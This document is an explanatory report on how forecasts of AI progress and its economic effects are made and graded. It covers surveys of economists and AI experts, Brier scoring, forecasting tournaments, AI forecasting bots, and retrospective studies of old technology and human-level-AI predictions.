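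Part of the rise in output per hour may also come from companies working their existing staff and equipment harder, as they often do when demand is strong. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that removes this effect. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman sees signs of a small gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

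The J-curve theory is hard to test against productivity data because low growth fits its investment phase and high growth fits its harvest phase. Neither result can refute the theory unless someone predicts when the first phase will end. Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon sets both a date and a growth figure.

### Where economists and AI experts disagree

Surveys can show whether people's growth forecasts differ because they disagree about AI or about the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

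The survey described three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario and predicted growth both overall and in the rapid scenario.

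| Group | Yearly US growth, 2025–29 | Same years, rapid scenario | Yearly US growth, 2045–49 | Same years, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts largely agreed about AI capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the survey, reports that economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61 percent and AI experts gave them 62 percent. Economists gave the rapid scenario alone a probability of 14 percent.

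Economists who expected only modest growth from much better AI most often cited slow adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

The groups differed most over how AI capability would affect growth. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects the economy to be growing by 3.5 percent a year two decades later, and the median AI expert expects 5.3 percent. The economy would double in 20 years at the economists' rate and in a little over 13 at the AI experts' rate. No group's median forecast came near the growth rates in GATE.

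Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among the economists themselves. About 80 percent of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent came from disagreement about what growth would be within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

That last figure is small even though the economists disagreed widely about how likely the rapid scenario was. A quarter gave it a probability of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But the median economist thought rapid progress would raise growth by less than one percentage point, so raising the probability from 7 to 20 percent changes the growth forecast by only about a tenth of a point. The same change in probability would move the forecast by more than two points for someone who expected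 growth of 20 percent in the rapid scenario. The survey shows what divides economists who expect AI to have modest effects, but it cannot show that AI's capability matters little to the forecasts of people who accept a model like GATE.

The result has other weaknesses. Respondents could have understood "rapid" AI progress differently, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about the economy was about AI. The survey also showed past growth rates beside the questions, which may have kept the forecasts close to those rates. But another of the institute's panels gave nearly the same economic forecasts when it answered similar questions in February 2026, even though its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the first group had.

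## Probability forecasts scored against outcomes

Brynjolfsson and Gordon will be able to settle their bet because they agreed on a number and a date in advance. Since the 1980s, researchers have done the same with many forecasts at once, asking for probabilities so that they could score each forecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected testable predictions about politics and economics from experts and waited to see which came true. In 2005 he reported that the experts had done little better than chance. In later tournaments some people did much better, and he called them superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of how well people could tell which events would happen. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary participants did 60 days ahead.

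### From a question to a score

A scored forecast starts with a question that has a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. For example, early in 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Such questions are hard to write well. In the tournament covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the site annulled 30 of the 327 questions, at least one of them because an ambiguity prevented a clear answer.

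Forecasters then give a probability, which they can usually change until the question closes. Someone who in January gave OpenAI a 20 percent chance of filing should have lowered that estimate as the weeks passed without a filing. Metaculus's usual score covers the whole time a question is open, so a person who reaches the right answer early scores higher than one who copies the crowd on the last day.

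The table calculates Brier scores for two invented forecasters, Ana and Karl. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The three outcomes are real and date from spring 2026.

| Question | Answer | Ana | Squared gap | Karl | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May? | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
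| Will March be the warmest March on record? | No | 20% | 0.0400 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will American gasoline average more than $4 a gallon in April? | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 | 10% | 0.8100 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.097** | | **0.272** |

Karl was closer on two of the three questions, but one confident mistake made his score worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes an event has probability p and states q, the expected score is:

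*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²*

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 percent and 0.30 by saying 100 percent. Without the squaring, exaggeration would improve the expected score from 0.42 for an honest 70 percent to 0.30 for a false 100 percent. Prizes can bring the problem back, because a forecaster may do better by taking wild risks if only the winner gets paid.

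Scores also measure more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament ended in yes, so someone who answered 33 percent to all of them would have been well calibrated and scored about 0.22 without knowing anything about any question. A good score may also only mean that the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise. Forecasters therefore need to answer the same questions to be compared fairly.

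### Combining forecasts

Metaculus combines forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median. On questions about a quantity, such as the number of cars Tesla will deliver, each person spreads probability over the possible values, and the site averages these distributions. Its public forecast also gives recent answers more weight. If that forecast were scored as a single user's, it would have ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

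Combining forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel. The average of Ana's and Karl's forecasts scores 0.156, which is better than the average of their two scores, 0.184, though worse than Ana's alone. Because the Brier score squares the gaps, an averaged forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. The median has no such guarantee, but a few extreme forecasts hardly affect it. Neither method can remove an error that everyone shares, as RAND's panels had already found.

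### The Metaculus AI tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament to collect forecasts of AI progress. It offered prize money and asked 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sorted the questions into four kinds: AI test scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

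Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on tests and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. Their economic forecasts were also slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance.

This could mean that AI improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects lagged. Prieto doubts the other measures show this. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends partly on conference deadlines.

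The AI forecasts were only a little better than chance. On a logarithmic scale where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. About 30 percent did worse than an even spread. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead. Questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts either, perhaps because even the least popular had about 25.

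### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they worked in teams and competed for prizes. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead participants to agree on the danger from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they still disagreed in most categories.

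The participants also made short-range forecasts, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
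| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these forecasts are treated as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Both groups would have done far better by answering 50 percent each time. But the four results are not independent. The participants stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a single misjudgement about how fast language models would improve could explain all four errors.

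The experts' greater optimism made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have expected fast progress in whatever technology they worked on, which turned out to be correct for AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

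Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many questions asked about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top sixth. The median still did not beat the trend formula.

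### The expert panel

The institute's monthly panel is much larger. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the panel's second survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of the four professions. Experts expected much faster progress than the public, and where they differed from superforecasters, they usually expected faster progress. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most of the panel's forecasts were still for much slower progress than the heads of AI laboratories were predicting.

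The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions, by 2040. AI appears to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the forecast will earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16, the same as if the solution had come in 2039. To measure how badly people misjudged the timing, the institute would have needed to ask about earlier deadlines too.

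### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
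| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
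| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, awaiting formal validation |

Heads of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that its largest company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

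Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so he was partly grading his own forecasts. His forecasts for both tests in the table were more optimistic than most panelists' but still far too low. He gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

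The date of the scorecard also favours its conclusion. In October, Todd could already mark a December forecast as too slow if events had overtaken it, but he could not yet mark one as too fast. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too fast.

Forecasters had done better the year before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews that year's open online survey. The median participant expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent by December, and the result was 40.7 percent. Participants knew that OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent. They expected 60 percent on a test of simple computer use, where AI reached 72.6 percent, and their forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. Todd attributes his later misses partly to doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would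 last. He had often chosen a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can answer the same questions as people and be scored the same way. Metaculus runs a simple forecasting bot that searches the news and gives the results to a model. The bot prompts the model to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes, and then to give a probability. The bot repeats this five times and combines the answers. Start-ups build more elaborate systems, in which several models research different parts of a question and debate the result.

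On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had warned the month before that such contests were closer to exhibition matches than strict comparisons. His *Tetlock Among the Machines*, in Telling the Future, argues that AI's main advantage is thoroughness. AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

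Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 they shared 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared ones could not get a bot onto the team. The score for a yes-or-no question depends on the probability each team gave to what happened:

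*bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)*

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the average scores for each season. The last column converts them into the probability the bots would have assigned to the correct answer if the professionals had assigned it 60 percent.

| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
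| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A tie does not prove that they are equal. The spring data were consistent with anything from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 points for the bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, compared with nine in spring. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

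The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test called ForecastBench, which draws its questions from data series such as share prices and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, better than the 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. Earlier that year, the institute's expert panel had predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median dates were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

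The institute acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that some of the market questions need little judgement. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is close to a question about a data series. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its example is fair.

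A harder test for AI is improving on an existing forecast. *The copier line* compares ForecastBench entries with the market prices the forecasters were shown. It finds that 442 of 527 entries would have scored better by copying the price, and that none demonstrably beat it.

### Short questions and distant outcomes

Traders and governments already pay for AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* names hedge funds as the quickest buyers and reports that the British start-up Mantic has worked for the British government. A government often needs a conditional forecast, such as what would happen to crime if it cut police budgets. Scoring is of little use for judging these forecasts, because the government tries only one of the two policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI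 systems on conditional questions around 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

Skill at forecasting short-range questions may also not carry over to long-range ones, as Open Philanthropy warned. In the persuasion tournament, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. It found almost no correlation, so the scores gave no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more.

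Superforecasters' poor results on AI suggest one reason why forecasting skill might not carry over from one subject to another. Metaculus advises its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Two-thirds of the site's yes-or-no questions end in no, so forecasters with this habit score well on most subjects. The habit fails when something changes quickly, and that failure is hard to predict from a forecaster's record on elections and interest rates.

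A tournament's choice of questions matters as much as its choice of forecasters. AI tournaments include many questions about test scores because organisers can settle them by looking up a number. Social effects are harder to score and can follow a different path from test results. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated AI's test results but were right that it would have little effect on total output or employment by late 2026. They would have looked too cautious in a tournament mainly about tests, but accurate in one mainly about economic statistics.

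Some of the most important questions can't be settled by looking up a number, so someone has to judge the outcome. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast AI's overall impact on society by 2040, in the panel's first survey in summer 2025 and again in 2026. The persuasion tournament dealt with a similar problem by naming the judge in advance. One of its questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

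## How old technology forecasts are graded

Organisers of modern forecasting tournaments decide in advance how they will judge each answer, but most forecasters of the 1960s named neither a judge nor a scoring rule, so anyone who grades their work now has to supply both. The grader collects old forecasts, rewrites loose wording as checkable claims, and finds out whether and when each event happened. Finally, the grader compares the success rate with a baseline, the rate that a random guess or a simple rule would have achieved. A choice at any of these steps can decide the result.

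*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, documents each step. Carie Mullins's team took 769 forecasts, nearly all with horizons of ten years or more, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including RAND's Delphi study and *The Year 2000*. The team could determine the outcomes of 435. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, says in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he chose documents whose authors seemed careful and wrote for serious readers. The results may therefore not hold for newspaper stories or banquet speeches.

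### One forecast, two readings

Mullins's team gave vague words in forecasts fixed meanings. "Several" meant four to ten, "significant" meant more than 15 percent, and "soon" meant within five years. The team treated "will", "likely" and "probably" as the same prediction, so a forecaster who was two-thirds sure got the same mark as one who was certain. It left out forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen.

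The team also required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1964 about 1984 has a horizon of 20 years, so the event had to happen between 1978 and 1990.

RAND forecast that in 1984 "automated libraries which look up and reproduce relevant material will greatly aid research". A generous grader could say that a computer network fulfilled this forecast if it let researchers at a few sites search the holdings of several libraries. A strict grader could require a system that let researchers in most fields find and print whole articles. Such systems became common only after publishers put their journals on the web.

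| | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 1971 | About 2000 |
| Was it true in 1984? | Yes | No |
| Did it first happen between 1978 and 1990? | No, too early | No, too late |

Mullins's team read RAND's forecast of automated libraries in 1984 generously, dated their arrival to 1971, and counted the forecast as a failure because they had arrived 13 years early. That seems unfair, because RAND had described what 1984 would be like, not when automated libraries would first appear. The forecast would have been a good basis for planning a library.

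The team marked at least three more of RAND's forecasts for 1984 as failures for the same reason. One was that a universal satellite system would improve communication around the world, and the Intelsat satellites covered the globe by 1969. Counting these four forecasts as correct would raise the success rate for expert opinion from 17 to 24 percent.

Open Philanthropy found similar cases elsewhere in the study. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2 percent of Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5 percent, but the forecast failed because the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985.

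Graders can also misjudge what happened. RAND expected that in 2000 doctors would be able to correct hereditary defects through molecular engineering. Mullins's team found no approved treatment as late as 2018 and marked the forecast as a failure, although French doctors had reported successful gene therapy in 2000. RAND also expected automation to reach "some types of decision making at the management level" by 1984. The team looked for machines that made senior managers' decisions and found none by 2015. If the team had looked at loan approvals, it would have found software making decisions that used to need a trained underwriter.

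### What counts as better than guessing

Mullins's team removed 12 forecasts with extreme errors and analysed the remaining 423, of which 36 percent succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trends, using numbers | 78 | 49% |
| Trends, judged without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Computer and economic models | 107 | 38% |
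| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | 21% |

Mullins concluded that every method was better than guessing, but the statistical test could not show this. It checked whether each method was significantly worse than a guess, and if a method was not, the team took that as proof that it was better. Expert opinion scored below the guess, though the difference could be due to chance. The other four methods in the table clearly beat the guess's score of 21 percent.

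The 21 percent success rate for guessing is probably too high, because the team calculated it by assuming that every predicted event would happen within 59 years. They could date only 236 of the 423 events, and many of the others had never happened. Any guessed date for an event that never happens is wrong, so a realistic rate for guesses would be nearer 12 percent, and expert opinion would beat it.

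Numerical trends did significantly better than expert opinion and scenarios. Their lead over models could be due to chance. This fits the good record of trend lines in computing, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the forecasts for each method came from only a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts that the team checked came from RAND's 1964 study, which covered Moon bases and weather control. Half of the numerical trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. The experts may have done worse because they had harder questions.

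Success rates in the study did not fall as the forecast horizon lengthened, but the forecasts' advantage over random guessing shrank. About a third of forecasts succeeded at ten years and at 11 to 20 years, and 37 percent succeeded at longer horizons. The 30 percent rule allows distant forecasts larger errors, which makes a lucky guess more likely. The team calculated that a random guess would succeed 12 percent of the time at ten years, 22 percent at twenty and 32 percent at thirty. Ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guesses, while the longest ones did only slightly better.

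In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported a more favourable result for military technology. They graded forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76 over about twenty years. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. Graders of *The Year 2000* had found the same advantage for computing and communications. The 0.76 is an average score, whereas Mullins measured the share of events that arrived within a set period, so the two figures do not show that the military forecasters were twice as good.

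### Why such studies teach less than people hoped

Muehlhauser wanted to learn how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. He concluded that he could learn little from past exercises, partly because of the vague wording and missing probabilities already described, and partly because even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For example, a 1980 American government report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's graders had counts for other years but not for 2000. Their estimates from two sets of figures were about 313 and 296, and the count also depends on how city boundaries are drawn.

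Forecasters seldom answered the same questions, and nobody assigned methods to them at random, so a grader cannot tell whether a good result came from the method, the person or the subject. Open Philanthropy's forecasts also differed from most of those in the studies, because its staff wrote them quickly and often about things with no past record.

The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from Philip Tetlock's study, which scored forecasts by political and economic experts. In the published scores, the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points for events one or two years ahead and about 16 points for events mostly three to five years ahead. Their forecasts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter horizons and 13 percent at the longer ones. People often cite the study to show that forecasts become useless after five years, but these declines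 are smaller than that claim implies. Too few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005 for Tetlock to report on them separately.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the future of AI, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if it gave a range. If a prediction gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

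The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date they were made. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

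Their most quoted finding was that experts and laypeople gave almost identical answers. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 lay predictions fell in the 16-to-25-year range. They concluded that experts added nothing of value on this question.

Katja Grace noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that marked predictions relying on "expert authority", meaning that an expert had given no further reasons or that a layperson had cited experts. This column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had explained their reasoning for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

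Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual background:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a great deal, so the claim that experts and laypeople gave the same answers no longer holds. The forecasts still disagree widely, and the theory about forecasters' deaths still fails, since neither finding depends on who counts as an expert. Forecasts in the collection as a whole also still cluster around twenty years, though much less so among AI researchers who were not trying to build human-level AI.

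Armstrong and Sotala compared when experts and non-experts expected AI, and took similar dates as a sign of similar skill. The correction does not show that experts were more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future and could not yet be checked.

They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excluded most predictions with long horizons.

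### Who publishes a date

A collection of published predictions leaves out people who never published their opinions. People who expect a field to succeed soon are also more likely to join it, and a prediction for the next few decades is more likely to be published than one for the next century. AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of these effects in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015). It guessed that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group moves the median date about two decades earlier, and that counting voluntary statements instead of survey answers has an effect of less than one decade. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but the differences in Armstrong's second count are in the same direction.

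The collection was also narrow. Muehlhauser (2016) looked at 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of it and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had met through the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Searchers with other contacts might have found a different pattern.

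### Were the first AI researchers all so optimistic?

Muehlhauser also read histories of AI and traced famous predictions to their sources, to see whether the field deserved its reputation for hype. Some of the predictions were indeed optimistic. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

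But the most extreme quotation is doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to travel around the Moon for months, though the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with the reporter said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

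Muehlhauser thinks writers have also misused Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, because they leave out his argument about comparative advantage. This defence is only partly convincing, because Simon was still wrong about when machines would be able to do that work.

Other researchers were more careful. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, only about a quarter expected adult human intelligence within 20 years. In 1963, Claude Shannon made two forecasts that were right but are not famous. He wrote that good translation would require a computer to have some notion of meaning, which might take some time. He also expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, unless someone made a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

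Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The collection he examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that high expectations could end in disaster.

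### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Writers who want to show that forecasting is hopeless quote the worst predictions, because a confident date that proved badly wrong makes a better story than a cautious paragraph by Shannon. Most early papers on AI gave no date to quote, though the researchers who wrote them may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky.

The date of grading adds another bias, even if nobody chooses the examples. Suppose that in 1970, 50 people forecast that a machine would arrive in 1990 and another 50 forecast 2030, and that it arrives in 2030. Someone who graded the forecasts in 2012 would find 50 failures and no successes, and might conclude that people in this field are always too optimistic, even though half of the forecasters were exactly right.

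Quoted successes are just as selective. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews describes acquaintances, including a founder of Anthropic, who bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important. Matthews had thought it a bad bet and now counts that as a mistake. But most people who made the same bet in 1970 or 1985 lost it, and they do not appear in lists of successes.

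### Grading again after 2026

A verdict of "has not happened" can become outdated, and Mullins's spreadsheet records the last year the team checked. For RAND's forecast that "high-IQ machines" would arrive in 2000, that year was 2018. The team defined them as machines that start and finish complex tasks without human prompting, but RAND's questionnaire had asked only for a high IQ score. ChatGPT reached such a score on verbal questions in 2023. The forecast still fails because the permitted period ended in about 2011, but a grader can now call it 23 years late instead of unfulfilled.

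The forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala found clustered at 16 to 25 years away should also be checked against the calendar years they imply. A 1970 forecast that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away meant 1986 to 1995, and it was wrong. The same forecast made in 2010 meant 2026 to 2035. In 2012 that looked like a repeat of the earlier mistake, but the dates that laboratory leaders gave in late 2026 mostly fall in the same period. If those leaders are right, the later forecasters will have been right too, though perhaps only because they repeated a familiar number at the right time.

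Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can predict the results of steady work but not the arrival of a new idea. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. If human-level AI depends on such an idea, a correct forecast of its date may be due more to luck than to skill.

Regrading should also cover pessimists. The Singularity Institute's collection included claims that AI was impossible, which have no deadline to miss. A grader who checks only dated forecasts will find many people who predicted AI too early and almost nobody who predicted it too late. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language models progressed faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts had expected.

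The early failures had encouraged readers to push later forecasts further into the future. Applying AI Impacts' estimate of a two-decade bias to the 2016 survey of researchers would have moved the forecast date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2071, but an AI system did so in 2025.
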